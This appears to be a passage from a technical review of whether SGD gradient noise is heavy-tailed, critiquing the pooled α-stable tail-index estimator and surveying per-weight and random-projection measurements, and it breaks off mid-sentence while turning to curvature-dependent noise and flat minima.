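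The conclusion drawn from even the corrected figure depends on which Gaussian it is compared with. The length of a Gaussian vector with a million independent coordinates of equal scale varies by only about 0.07% from draw to draw, but it varies far more if most of the variance lies in a few directions. Anisotropic Gaussian noise can therefore produce a much wider histogram of lengths than isotropic noise, without having power-law tails.

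### How the estimator works

The estimator comes from Mohammadi, Mohammadpour and Ogata (2015), in *On estimating the tail index and the spectral measure*, who designed it for α-stable distributions and applied it to financial data. It uses the rate at which sums grow. If one adds m independent draws from a symmetric α-stable distribution, the sum has the same distribution as a single draw multiplied by m^(1/α). One can therefore work out α by comparing the size of sums with the size of single draws:

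1. Take K numbers X₁, X₂, …, where K = K₁ × K₂.
2. Cut them into K₂ consecutive blocks of K₁ numbers, and add up each block to get a sum Y.
3. Average log|X| over all the numbers, and log|Y| over all the blocks.
4. Divide the difference between the averages by log K₁.

The result is an estimate of 1/α:

1/α̂ = (mean of log|Y| − mean of log|X|) / log K₁

Taking logarithms keeps the averages finite even when the variance or the mean does not exist. The scale of the noise cancels out, so nobody has to estimate it separately.

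The method was very accurate on simulated α-stable data over a wide range of α. Şimşekli and colleagues tested it with K₁ = 100 and K₂ = 1,000, repeating the test 100 times for each of 100 values of α. They preferred it to classical tail estimators because some of those can fail on α-stable data.

The problem is the data the researchers gave the estimator. At fixed weights, they divided the n training examples into n/b separate minibatches and computed the noise vector for each one. With d weights, this gives d × n/b numbers. They then joined the noise vectors into one long vector and treated its entries as draws from a single distribution. For K₁ they used a divisor of K close to √K.

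The released code lists the noise in every weight for the first minibatch, then for the second, and so on. On MNIST, a network with three layers of weights and 100 units in each hidden layer has 89,400 weights. Batches of 100 give 600 minibatches, so the vector has 53.64 million entries. The code would set K₁ to 7,200, which gives 7,450 blocks. One minibatch fills about 12 blocks, so nearly every sum Y adds up the noise in 7,200 neighbouring weights on the same minibatch.

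The estimator therefore almost never adds up errors from different minibatches, although the jump theory concerns how the noise varies between minibatches. The sums across weights provide information about that variation only if every weight's noise is an independent draw from the same distribution.

### Gaussian noise that looks heavy-tailed

Panigrahi, Goyal and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Gaussianity of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, objected that the estimator is known to work only if the data are α-stable, which the 2019 paper they were criticising had assumed. The estimator also requires the coordinates of the noise to be independent and identically distributed, an assumption they called invalid for typical over-parameterised networks. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics*, objected to a similar "hidden strict assumption" that the noise is isotropic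 and follows the same distribution in every dimension. They repeated the measurement on a three-layer MNIST network and found that the noise looked heavy-tailed across coordinates but approximately Gaussian across minibatches.

A short calculation shows how large the error can be. Suppose the noise in every weight is Gaussian and independent of the rest, but has a different standard deviation s in each weight. For one weight, the average of log|X| is log s − 0.635. Averaged over all weights, this is the logarithm of the geometric mean of the standard deviations, minus the same constant. If the noisier weights are evenly spread over the blocks, each block sum is Gaussian with a standard deviation of √K₁ times their root mean square. The constants cancel, leaving

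1/α̂ = 1/2 + log(root-mean-square scale / geometric-mean scale) / log K₁

If all the scales are equal, the last term is zero and α̂ is 2, as it should be. The root mean square of unequal numbers is always larger than their geometric mean, so any difference in scale pushes the estimate below 2.

In the earlier example, 1% of the weights have noise 100 times as large as the rest, so the root-mean-square scale is 10.05 and the geometric mean is 1.05. With K₁ = 1,000, the formula gives 1/α̂ = 0.827, so the estimate is about 1.21. Infinite-variance noise would give a similar estimate, but the noise in every weight here is Gaussian.

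Correlation has a similar effect. Suppose the scales are equal but every pair of weights has a correlation of ρ. The variance of a block sum is then 1 + (K₁ − 1)ρ times what it would be under independence. At ρ = 0.1 and K₁ = 1,000, this factor is about 101 and the estimate is 1.20. With perfect correlation, the sum of 1,000 errors is exactly 1,000 times as large as one error, and the estimate is 1, the value for a Cauchy distribution.

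The table gives the value that the estimator would approach with many blocks:

| Noise in the pooled vector | K₁ = 1,000 | K₁ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| α-stable with α = 1.2, independent | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Gaussian, equal scales, independent | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Gaussian, 1% of weights 100 times noisier | 1.21 | 1.51 |
| Gaussian, every pair correlated at 0.1 | 1.20 | 1.09 |
| Gaussian, perfectly correlated | 1.00 | 1.00 |
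| Laplace, equal scales, independent | 1.85 | 1.92 |

The Laplace distribution has exponential tails and finite variance, so its row illustrates the objection that the method assumes α-stable data. The estimate approaches 2 as the block size K₁ grows, but the error in 1/α̂ shrinks only in proportion to 1/log K₁, so halving it requires squaring the block size. Convergence is equally slow when the scales are unequal. With correlated noise, larger blocks make the estimate worse.

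The estimator also cannot identify power laws with finite variance. Independent draws with a tail index of 3 would give an estimate near 2 in large enough blocks, as Gaussian draws would. The Hill estimator, which uses the largest values in a sample, can give estimates above 2. Wang and colleagues used it and concluded that the noise in their own networks had much lighter tails than any α-stable distribution with α below 2.

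### Are such differences and correlations realistic?

In a fully connected network on MNIST, some of the correlation comes directly from the data. On a single example, the gradient for a first-layer weight is the pixel's value times an error signal at the unit the weight feeds. The released code rescales the pixels so that the black background is −0.42 rather than 0. If two pixels are black in every image, their weights to the same unit therefore have exactly the same noise on every minibatch. Most of an MNIST image is background, and the code places the 784 weights that feed each unit next to each other.

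In the extreme case, all the weights into one unit would have identical errors, while errors at different units would be independent. With Gaussian errors of equal scale and K₁ = 7,200, the estimate would be about 1.14. Real digits vary in the middle of the image, so the extreme case exaggerates the correlation within a unit. It also ignores differences in noise strength between units, which would lower the estimate further. The first layer holds 88% of the weights in the example network, so its structure would strongly affect the whole-network estimate. That would fit the observation by Şimşekli and colleagues that the whole-network estimate was closer to those of the first layers than to those of the last.

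This calculation shows that the kind of network they used can produce an estimate between 1.1 and 1.2 without heavy-tailed noise. It does not prove that the noise in their networks was Gaussian.

The code has another possible source of error. A unit in these networks outputs zero when its input is negative, and some units may output zero for every example. The weights into such a unit have a gradient of exactly zero, and so does their noise. Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, *SGD Tail-Index Analysis* adds about 2 × 10^(−16) before taking the logarithm, so each of these weights contributes −36 to the average of log|X|. If 10% of the noise entries were zero and the rest were independent Gaussian draws with a standard deviation of 0.0001, the estimate with K₁ = 7,200 would be about 1.27. Şimşekli and colleagues do not report how many of their units output zero for every example, so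 it is hard to say whether this mattered.

The early dip in α is ambiguous for the same reasons. It could mean that the tails became heavier, that the noise grew in one part of the network, or that the errors in different weights became more correlated. The last two would be unsurprising when the loss is changing quickly and accuracy is about to collapse. The fall in accuracy shows that the network changed abruptly, but it does not show that one unrepresentative minibatch caused the change.

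### The same estimator without pooling

The estimator of Mohammadi and colleagues does not require pooling the weights. Its version for vectors treats each vector as a single draw and replaces the absolute value with the vector's length. The vectors must be independent of each other and come from the same α-stable distribution, but their coordinates can have different scales and be correlated.

Applied to SGD, this version would add up noise vectors from different minibatches. The sum of K₁ independent Gaussian vectors has the same distribution as one of them multiplied by √K₁, whatever the correlations between weights, so the estimate would be 2 for every Gaussian row in the table above, apart from sampling error.

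The function in the released code already accepts a matrix and computes the length of each row. The pooling problem arises because the main program flattens the noise matrix into a single column before calling that function. Without this step, 600 minibatches would provide only 600 draws instead of 53.64 million, and setting K₁ = 24 would give 25 sums. The smaller sample would still be better evidence because it would be of the right quantity, and more random minibatches can always be drawn at the same weights.

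Some direct evidence suggests that the estimator works on suitable data. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) examined noise in the first layer of AlexNet with batches of 128. Where the noise passed a standard test for Gaussian data, the estimated tail index was 2, the correct value for a Gaussian. The paper also objects to using an α-stable index at all, because choosing this family assumes an infinitely long tail before looking at a finite sample.

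### Why the batch-size result does not settle the question

The estimated tail index is nearly constant across batch sizes, which looks like strong evidence for α-stable noise, because averaging does not change the index of such noise. If the noise had finite variance, one might expect the estimate to rise to 2 as the batches grow.

But a pooled estimate need not rise even if the noise in every weight becomes perfectly Gaussian. A larger batch reduces the standard deviation of the noise by the same factor in every weight, so the ratio of the root-mean-square scale to the geometric mean stays the same, as do the correlations between weights. For a given K₁, the formula predicts the same α̂ at every batch size.

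In the actual procedure, K₁ also changes, because larger batches mean fewer minibatches. A hundredfold increase in batch size reduces K₁ about tenfold. If K₁ falls from 20,000 to 2,000, the estimate drops from 1.37 to 1.25 in the example with unequal scales and rises from 1.13 to 1.18 in the example with a correlation of 0.1. If the noise has both unequal scales and correlation, these changes could partly cancel. We would therefore expect a nearly constant estimate both from α-stable noise and from anisotropic or correlated Gaussian noise.

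The size of the noise at different batch sizes would have been more informative than α̂. If the noise is α-stable with α = 1.1, a batch 100 times larger reduces the typical error only to about 66% of its previous size, compared with 10% for Gaussian noise. The estimator removes the overall scale, so this difference cannot be detected from α̂.

### Could the stability test have caught the problem?

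In the longer paper, Şimşekli and colleagues tested whether the noise was α-stable. A variable has a symmetric α-stable distribution exactly when the sum of two independent copies, and the sum of three, have the same distribution as the original apart from scale. So they split the observations into three equal parts, estimated α from the first, and compared this with an estimate from the term-by-term sum of the other two. They made a similar comparison with four parts and a sum of three. They accepted the noise as stable if the larger of the two differences was no more than about 0.05.

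On MNIST, the whole-network noise always passed, and the hidden layers passed too. On CIFAR-10, some networks exceeded the threshold, but the researchers considered the excess too small to violate their assumption. In networks with 256 units per layer, the noise of the whole network appeared strongly α-stable, while the noise of some hidden layers was very far from it. The researchers suggested that the first layer was dominating the whole-network result. This is plausible, since the first layer holds between 70% and 92% of the weights in the three-, five- and seven-layer networks that they tested at this width. It also means that a pass for the whole network is weak evidence that the noise in the other layers is α-stable.

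The test would not have detected the pooling problem, because pooled Gaussian noise can pass it. If the term-by-term sums add each weight's error on one minibatch to its error on another, the standard deviation of every weight's error grows by a factor of √2. The ratios between scales and the correlations stay the same, so the two estimates of α agree apart from sampling error.

If the sums combine errors from unrelated weights instead, the scales become slightly more even. In the example where 1% of the weights are 100 times noisier, the estimate rises from 1.209 to 1.217 for sums of two and 1.225 for sums of three. Both increases are well below 0.05, so this noise would pass the test as α-stable with an index of about 1.2, even though the noise in every weight is Gaussian.

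Part of the reason is that the theorem concerns whole distributions, while the test compares only two values of α̂ and so misses anything that distorts both equally. A simple alternative would be to vary K₁, which should not change the estimate for independent α-stable draws but does change it in most of the problematic cases in the table. Another would be to shuffle the pooled vector before forming the blocks. Order makes no difference for independent, identically distributed draws, so a change in the estimate would show that neighbouring entries were related. Shuffling would not detect unequal scales that were already evenly spread, so neither check is sufficient alone.

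### Replies and later use

The longer version of the 2019 paper cites Panigrahi and colleagues and accepts that noise can be Gaussian at the start of training, in large networks with large batches, though it says this property is "destroyed quickly". This responds to their finding about early training, but not to their objection that the coordinates are neither independent nor identically distributed.

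Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues, who included two of the three original authors, later described the 2019 result more narrowly. They wrote that the noise had been heavy-tailed "under an isotropic model", and that the Lévy-driven equation assumed isotropic noise that did not depend on the weights. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama had criticised essentially this assumption. Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues did not withdraw the claim of heavy tails, however, and said that follow-up studies had confirmed it.

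Their own measurements were of the tails of the weights, not the noise. For linear regression, they avoided pooling by repeating training 1,600 times and treating the averaged weight vector from each run as one draw. Thousands of runs would have taken too much computation for neural networks, so there they pooled the weights within each layer. They justified this with a theoretical result that weights in the same layer become independent in an infinitely wide two-layer network. Estimating each layer separately removes differences between layers, but differences and correlations within a layer can remain in a network of ordinary width.

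They also computed the estimate with several values of K₁ and took the median. This reduces the effect of any one arbitrary choice, but it hides variation that could have revealed a problem. However, the estimates for some layers of a convolutional network were about 2, so pooling does not force every estimate to be low.

Later papers from the same line of research defend the estimator. *Algorithmic Stability of Heavy-Tailed Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares* (2022) applies it to averaged weights to meet its requirement of α-stable data, and reports similar results from alternative estimators. *Approximate Heavy Tails in Offline (Multi-Pass) Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), which Şimşekli co-wrote, cites the estimator's proven convergence to the true index and its small errors in the 2019 simulations. These are good reasons to use the estimator on independent α-stable draws,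 but they do not answer the objection that pooled gradient noise does not consist of such draws.

Other researchers have treated the method with varying caution. Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021) studied an algorithm that learns from rewards in *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, and moved their α estimates to an appendix because of the estimator's limitations. Their main results use the kurtosis of gradient lengths, which compares the fourth power of deviations with the square of the variance. This avoids treating weights as interchangeable but does not give a tail index. *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers* (2023) reused the 2019 implementation and openly stated the assumption that all components share one index. The theory in *Statistical Inference for Stochastic Gradient Descent* still uses a single fixed index, and only a simulation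 lets the index vary between coordinates and over time.

The assumption has also lost support among researchers who believe the noise is heavy-tailed. *Revisiting the Noise Model of Stochastic Gradient Descent* calls the 2019 claim "purportedly debunked" and sets out to defend it. But an earlier version, *Revisiting the Noise Model of SGD*, argues that different weights keep distinct noise properties throughout training. If that is right, a single index for the whole network is the wrong quantity to estimate, even if the noise in many individual weights is heavy-tailed.

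## Is the noise across minibatches heavy-tailed?

The jump theory requires the noise across minibatches to be heavy-tailed, but the pooled estimates of 2019 could not isolate this noise. Researchers who measured it one weight or one fixed direction at a time found that it is often non-Gaussian when minibatches are small and gets closer to Gaussian as they grow, as expected if its variance is finite. Most of these researchers reject α-stable noise, but Battash and Lindenbaum argue that an α-stable distribution describes the noise in individual weights better than a Gaussian does.

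Most of these studies use significance tests. Such a test assumes that the data are Gaussian and calculates a p-value, the probability that Gaussian data would look at least as unusual as the observed data. Researchers usually reject the assumption if p is below 0.05, so Gaussian data pass about 95% of the time. Non-Gaussian data can also pass, especially when the sample is small. A failed test does not imply a power law either, since most non-Gaussian distributions don't have power-law tails.

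### Random directions

Panigrahi and colleagues trained several image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, including AlexNet and the deeper VGG16 and ResNet18. Every 100 steps they drew 1,000 random minibatches of the size used in training and computed the noise vector for each. They projected these vectors onto 1,000 random directions and ran two standard tests of whether the projections onto each direction were Gaussian. As a check, they ran the same tests on artificial α-stable data and could reject, with high confidence, that the data were Gaussian for α between about 0.2 and 1.8.

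The noise in ResNet18 looked Gaussian throughout training with batches of 4,096, only at first with batches of 256, and never with batches of 32. Other architectures gave similar results.

Panigrahi and colleagues thought the noise at batch size 32 was unlikely to be α-stable, because averaging α-stable noise over more examples leaves α unchanged, so the noise at 4,096 would be non-Gaussian too. This is a good argument, but they used a separate training run for each batch size, so the measurements at 32 and 4,096 come from different weights. Measuring several batch sizes at the same weights would have given a cleaner comparison.

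A projection can also look Gaussian when the noise in single weights does not. The projection of the noise U onto a random unit vector v is

v₁U₁ + v₂U₂ + … + v_dU_d

where each coefficient is about 1/√d in size. If the terms are roughly independent, with finite variances of similar size, the central limit theorem applies to this sum even when the minibatch is a single example. The averaging that makes it Gaussian is then over weights, not over examples.

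For example, suppose one weight in a network of a million has α-stable noise with α = 1.2 and a scale of 1, and the rest have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. In 1,000 minibatches, the noise in that one weight would be more than ten units from zero about 36 times. But the weight's coefficient in a random projection is about 0.001, so its noise would have to exceed 5,000 units to move the projection by five standard deviations. That happens about once in 50,000 minibatches, so the tests would almost certainly miss the heavy tail.

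The noise that the 2019 paper proposed would be visible in projections, because if every weight has independent α-stable noise with the same α, every projection is α-stable with that α. Projections also remain heavy-tailed if an unrepresentative minibatch increases the noise in most weights at once.

A random projection also mixes the noise less than one would expect from the number of weights. Xie and colleagues found that in LeNet, a small convolutional network, the k-th largest eigenvalue of the noise covariance on CIFAR-10 falls roughly as k^(−1.3). A few directions contain most of the variance, so a random projection averages over the equivalent of only about ten components of equal variance. Projected noise that looks Gaussian is therefore good evidence against jumps that involve the whole network, but weak evidence about jumps in a few weights.

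### One weight at a time

Xie and colleagues also tested the weights individually. They froze LeNet, either before or after training, and computed its gradient on 5,000 minibatches of 100 examples. At fixed weights, the gradient and the noise in a given weight differ only by a constant, so a test for Gaussian shape gives the same answer for both. The table shows how many of their tests were consistent with each distribution:

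| LeNet, batch size 100 | Across coordinates: power law | Across coordinates: Gaussian | Across minibatches: power law | Across minibatches: Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untrained | 81.8% | 0.3% | 0% | 66.8% |
| CIFAR-10, trained | 69.2% | 0% | 0% | 56.6% |
| MNIST, untrained | 76.6% | 0.2% | 0.08% | 65.1% |
| MNIST, trained | 60.6% | 0.2% | 0.05% | 62.0% |

The same gradients therefore usually look like a power law across coordinates and almost never across minibatches, which supports the objection to pooling.

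Xie and colleagues state the rule for the Gaussian test backwards in their text, saying that p-values above 0.05 lead to rejection, but their tables follow the usual rule. For the untrained network on CIFAR-10, tests across minibatches had an average p-value of 0.34 and 66.8% passed, while tests across coordinates had an average p-value of 0.001 and 0.3% passed.

The two tests also used different parts of the data. The Gaussian test used only 100 randomly chosen values for each weight, so it can miss moderate departures from a Gaussian. If Gaussian noise passes 95% of the time and some non-Gaussian noise also passes, a pass rate of 66.8% means that at most about 70% of the weights had Gaussian noise.

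The power-law test used the 1,000 largest values. On CIFAR-10, these are the top 1.6% of LeNet's 62,006 weights, but the top 20% of the 5,000 minibatches. A weight's noise across minibatches could therefore fail the test even if its outermost 1% or 2% followed a power law, because most of the 1,000 values would come from closer to the middle of the distribution. But α-stable noise with α near 1 would usually pass, because it follows a power law closely over its whole top 20%. The noise across minibatches almost always failed, which is strong evidence against the values near 1 that Şimşekli and colleagues reported, at least for LeNet. It is weaker evidence against a power law that appears only on very rare minibatches.

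For ResNet18, about 93% of weights passed the Gaussian test at batch size 100, with an average p-value of 0.50. Perfectly Gaussian noise would give 95% and 0.5. Limited memory allowed only 200 minibatches, and the threshold for the power-law test corresponds to a sample of 200. The power-law test across minibatches therefore seems to have covered every value, not just the tail, so its low pass rate of 1.3% to 1.4% provides little evidence about the tail.

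Xie and colleagues also varied the batch size at fixed weights, using the untrained LeNet on MNIST:

| Batch size | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights passing as Gaussian | 12.6% | 21.5% | 28.5% | 50.9% | 65.1% | 74.5% | 75.5% |

The share passing as a power law never exceeded 0.25%. The share passing as Gaussian rose steadily up to a batch size of 300, which fits the central limit theorem, but it was still well below 95% at 1,000. Xie and colleagues suggest that the noise in some weights may be neither Gaussian nor a power law.

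### Slow convergence to a Gaussian

If the noise has finite variance, it approaches a Gaussian as the batch size grows, but the batch may need to be very large before the noise is close to Gaussian. Wu, Luo and colleagues develop this explanation in *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics*.

They first show that the gradient noise has finite variance. They hold the weights fixed and assume the data have finite fourth moments. A layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies an activation function. The usual activation functions are Lipschitz, meaning a change in the input changes the output by at most a fixed multiple of that change, so every layer's output has finite variance if its input does. They then work backwards from the loss and show that the error signal at each layer also has finite variance. The gradient for a weight is the product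 of an error signal and an input, and the assumption about fourth moments keeps the variance of this product finite.

The Berry–Esseen theorem then limits how far the noise can be from a Gaussian. If a weight's gradient on one random example deviates from its mean by X, with standard deviation σ, the theorem says

largest gap between the cumulative distributions ≤ A · E|X|³ / (σ³√b)

where b is the batch size and A is a constant of about 0.47. The gap shrinks only as 1/√b, and it can start out large if a few examples have much larger gradients than the rest.

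If a weight's gradient is +1 or −1, with equal probability, on one example in 1,000 and zero on all others, the ratio E|X|³/σ³ is about 32. Guaranteeing a gap below 0.05 would then require batches of nearly 90,000, more than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. The noise may become nearly Gaussian at smaller batch sizes, because the theorem gives only an upper limit on the gap. With batches of 128, about 88% of minibatches contain none of these rare examples and produce no noise in this weight. Most of the others contain one, which produces noise of about 2.8 standard deviations. The noise comes in bursts and is clearly non-Gaussian, but it has no power-law tail.

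Wu and colleagues tested whether the gradient noise in individual weights was Gaussian, using AlexNet and ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10. In ResNet-56, more than 85% of the weights in each layer passed the test even with batches of 64. AlexNet's results varied much more. In its fourth convolutional layer, almost no weights passed at batch size 64. At batch size 2,048, 56% passed when they tested 600 minibatches and 74% when they tested 200. E|X|³/σ³ also tended to be largest in the fourth and fifth convolutional layers, as their explanation predicts.

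The gap between 56% and 74% shows how much a pass rate depends on sample size. A larger sample makes small departures from a Gaussian easier to detect, so pass rates from studies with different numbers of minibatches are hard to compare. The test also counted weights with no noise as Gaussian, which inflates the pass rate.

Whether the noise looks Gaussian also depends on the architecture and the stage of training. In plain AlexNet, the Gaussian share in the third and fourth convolutional layers tended to fall during training. With batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network using the statistics of each minibatch, the share stayed high in all the convolutional layers. A measurement on one untrained network therefore cannot show whether the noise is heavy-tailed in networks generally.

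### What a finite training set rules out

If the training set is finite, the noise is bounded and therefore has finite variance, without any of these assumptions. A minibatch gradient is an average over examples, so the noise in the gradient for any weight cannot exceed the largest deviation of a single example's gradient from the mean. Any power law can hold only up to this bound.

Tong, Ikeda and Kawasumi (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for SGD under β-Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise*, accept this point but note that bounded noise can still be harmful because the bound may be very large. They add that the noise can be unbounded when each step draws fresh data instead of sampling from a fixed dataset. Wu and colleagues point out, though, that pixel values have a limited range even in fresh data. Text is similarly limited when its length and vocabulary are finite.

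The range over which minibatch noise could follow a power law shrinks sharply as batch size grows. Suppose the gradients of 50,000 examples follow a power law with α = 1.5 all the way up to the largest one. The largest is then about 50,000^(1/1.5), or 1,360, times the typical size. When it appears in a minibatch, it shifts the average by about (n/b)^(1/α) times the typical noise, where n is the number of examples and b is the batch size. That is about 53 times for batches of 128 but only about 5 times for batches of 4,096.

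Such noise would not look Gaussian even at a batch size of 4,096. If a single example out of 50,000 accounts for nearly all the variance, it appears in about 8% of batches of that size, and the excess kurtosis of the noise is about 12, compared with 0 for a Gaussian and 3 for a Laplace distribution. The Gaussian results of Panigrahi and colleagues at 4,096 are therefore evidence against power-law gradients of this kind, despite the cut-off.

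The cut-off also limits how far the exit-time theorems apply to SGD. As with standard gradient clipping, no single step can cross a basin once the step size is small enough, so the small-step limit behind the Lévy exit law does not describe training on a finite dataset. The exit law might still be a good approximation at the step sizes people use, if the noise follows a power law up to values large enough for one step to cross the basin. Testing this would require measuring the largest noise values and the basin's width in the same network.

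Much of optimisation theory nevertheless allows the variance to be infinite. In *Can SGD Handle Heavy-Tailed Noise?*, Fatkhullin, Hübler and Lan (2026) show that if SGD starts at the minimum of x²/2 and takes one step with infinite-variance noise, the expected loss becomes infinite. On a finite training set, the expected loss could become very large but not infinite. Their main results assume only that the average of |gradient|^p is bounded for some p above 1 and up to 2, which light-tailed noise can also satisfy. They cite measurements by Şimşekli and colleagues and by Battash and his co-authors as motivation, but add no independent evidence that the noise is heavy-tailed.

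### Fitting an α-stable distribution to each weight

Battash and Lindenbaum defended heavy-tailed noise in *Revisiting the Noise Model of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, using measurements across minibatches. They took trained networks, computed the noise in 150 randomly chosen weights on every minibatch of the dataset, and fitted three models: a Gaussian, an α-stable distribution with one α shared by all the weights, and an α-stable distribution with a separate α for each weight. They measured the squared error between each fitted curve and the observed distribution. The networks were three ResNets trained on CINIC-10, a larger relative of CIFAR-10, and the language model BERT fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical. These are the average errors, multiplied by ten:

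| Network and batch size | Gaussian | One shared α | Separate α for each weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, 400 | 1.39 | 1.55 | 0.65 |
| ResNet34, 400 | 1.58 | 2.31 | 1.15 |
| ResNet50, 400 | 1.42 | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| BERT, 8 | 2.15 | 1.98 | 0.71 |
| BERT, 32 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

In all three ResNets, a shared α fitted worse than a Gaussian. These results count against the 2019 model, which gave every weight the same tail index, although Battash and Lindenbaum present them as a defence of heavy-tailed noise.

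A separate α for each weight gives the lowest error in every row, but this result is much weaker than it looks. A Gaussian is an α-stable distribution with α fixed at 2, so if both curves are chosen to minimise squared error, the α-stable one can always fit at least as well. Even if the noise were exactly Gaussian, a sample would look slightly heavier-tailed by chance about half the time, and the α-stable fit would then have the lower error.

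In the 2024 version, Battash, Wolf and Lindenbaum extended the measurements to 10,000 weights per network and to more kinds of model. The α-stable fit was better for more than 99% of weights in six ImageNet classifiers, about 97% in CLIP (which matches images with text), and 88% to 97% in three image generators. These shares are far above half, so chance cannot explain them. The noise in nearly all these weights therefore has a sharper peak or heavier tails than a Gaussian, but its tails may not follow a power law.

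Squared error depends mostly on the centre of a distribution. For a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution that both have a standard deviation of 1, the squared difference between the two curves is more than 200,000 times as large at zero as at five standard deviations. A model could therefore be badly wrong about the rare large values that cause jumps with little effect on its squared error.

An α-stable curve can also fit light-tailed noise well. For Laplace noise, the α-stable curve with the smallest squared error has an α of about 1.2, and the best Gaussian's error is about five times as large. Anyone who compared only these two families would prefer the one with infinite variance, although every moment of a Laplace distribution is finite. But Laplace noise alone would not explain the largest differences. For one ImageNet classifier, the Gaussian's error was about 20 times that of the α-stable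 fit, which suggests a more extreme shape than a Laplace distribution.

The effect of batch size is more informative. A Gaussian would fit α-stable noise equally badly at every batch size. When Battash, Wolf and Lindenbaum doubled the batch from 32 to 64, the Gaussian's error fell by 26% to 42% in all six ImageNet classifiers. In BERT it fell almost sixfold between batches of 8 and 32. In CLIP the error showed no steady trend. If the errors are comparable across batch sizes, the results for BERT and the ImageNet classifiers suggest that the noise has finite variance and gradually approaches a Gaussian as the batch grows.

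The tail estimates for the three ResNets used little data. CINIC-10 has 90,000 training images, so one pass with batches of 400 gives only 225 values per weight. The small sample may also help to reconcile these results with those of Xie and colleagues, who found that the noise for about 93% of ResNet18's weights passed as Gaussian. Noise can pass a Gaussian test on 100 values and still be slightly closer to an α-stable curve than to a Gaussian one.

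Battash and Lindenbaum attribute the disagreement partly to an earlier test that favoured Gaussian noise but used untrained weights. The effect of training seems too small to be the main reason. In the later tests by Xie and colleagues, training lowered LeNet's Gaussian share by only three to ten percentage points and had almost no effect on ResNet18's.

### Between a Gaussian and a power law

Comparing only Gaussian and α-stable noise leaves out most possible distributions. Tong and colleagues, who describe the tail law as still under debate, propose a class between the two. They call X β-heavy-tailed, with scale K and β above 1, if

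E[exp((ln(|X|/K + 1))^β)] ≤ 2

The probability of a value beyond x is then at most of order exp(−c(ln x)^β) for some positive c. At β = 1 this expression would be a power law, x^(−c). For any β above 1 it falls faster than every power law, so all moments are finite, but it can still fall much more slowly than an exponential. The standard example is a lognormal variable, whose logarithm is Gaussian.

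A lognormal tail is easy to mistake for a power law over a limited range. Suppose the size of the noise is lognormal and its natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 1.5. Around 10 times the median, the tail falls like a power law with an exponent of about 1.3. The exponent rises to about 2.2 around 100 times the median and 3.2 around 1,000 times. In 1,000 minibatches, only about one value would exceed 100 times the median. A researcher with that much data could easily conclude that the variance is infinite, even though all moments of a lognormal are finite.

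This example shows only what could happen, because Tong and colleagues chose the class to prove convergence results and do not measure the noise. The near-lognormal distributions they cite come from related quantities, such as the size of the gradients passed back between layers. Still, noise of this kind would be non-Gaussian at small batch sizes and become Gaussian at large ones, which matches the measurements.

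### Language models

The most direct evidence here about language models comes from BERT. At batch size 8, even a stable distribution with a single shared α fitted its noise slightly better than a Gaussian did, unlike in the ResNets. At batch size 32, the Gaussian fitted slightly better in the 2024 version.

These measurements come from fine-tuning a 2018 model on short sentences, so they are a poor basis for conclusions about training a large language model from scratch, which uses far more varied text and much larger batches. Xie and colleagues list larger Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, as future work. Tong and colleagues also cite a 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues among reports of gradient noise that a Gaussian describes poorly.

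In a language model, rare words can make the noise non-Gaussian even if the gradients have no power-law tail. The model represents each word, or piece of a word, by its own set of input weights. When BERT is fine-tuned as a classifier, a batch that does not contain a word gives no gradient for that word's input weights. If the word is rare, the gradient for these weights is zero for many steps and then suddenly large, as in the earlier case of one relevant example in 1,000. Larger batches contain the word more often, so the noise in its weights is more regular.

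## Can Gaussian noise favour flat minima as well?

Even if gradient noise is close to Gaussian, it could lead training to flat or wide minima. The argument by Şimşekli and colleagues that Gaussian noise favours deep minima over wide ones assumes that the noise is equally strong in every direction and at every point in weight space. The strength of real SGD noise varies with both direction and position. When Gaussian noise is stronger in steeper directions, theory predicts that it favours flat minima, and this preference can be much stronger than the one heavy tails produce.

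### Why the noise follows the curvature

At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients on single examples average to zero, but most of them are not zero. In a steep direction, a small change in the weights changes the network's outputs a lot, so these gradients are large and rarely cancel out in a small batch, which makes the noise large. Both the gradients and the noise are small in a flat direction.

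The usual derivation has three steps. Write gᵢ for the gradient on example i.

1. The noise has covariance C/b, as before, with C = (average of gᵢgᵢᵀ) − ∇f∇fᵀ.
2. Near a minimum the full gradient ∇f is close to zero, so the second term drops out.
3. The average of gᵢgᵢᵀ is known as the Fisher information matrix. If the loss is the negative logarithm of a predicted probability, and the predicted probabilities are correct, this matrix is approximately the Hessian H.

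The noise covariance near a good minimum is therefore about H/b. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama compared the two matrices entry by entry for a three-layer network on MNIST and found a correlation of up to 0.999 after training. On Avila, a dataset of page-layout features from a medieval Bible, the covariance was 1.004 times H/b. The relation also held approximately in untrained networks, where the derivation does not apply.

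*The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) is credited with showing that anisotropic noise often leads to flatter minima than isotropic noise. The direction of the noise matters because, at a minimum, a random displacement with covariance Σ raises the loss by about half the trace of HΣ on average, where H is the Hessian of the loss. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, with a curvature of 10 in ten directions and zero in the rest. Noise with total variance v raises the loss by 0.05v if it is spread evenly, but by 5v, a hundred times as much, if it all lies in the ten steep directions.

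### Curvature inside the exponent

In Kramers' law, which assumes constant, isotropic noise of strength D, the mean time to cross a barrier of height Δ grows like exp(Δ/D), and the curvature stays outside the exponential. In SGD, the noise strength along a direction with curvature h is D = ηh/(2b), which puts the curvature inside the exponent. The formula of Xie, Sato and Sugiyama is

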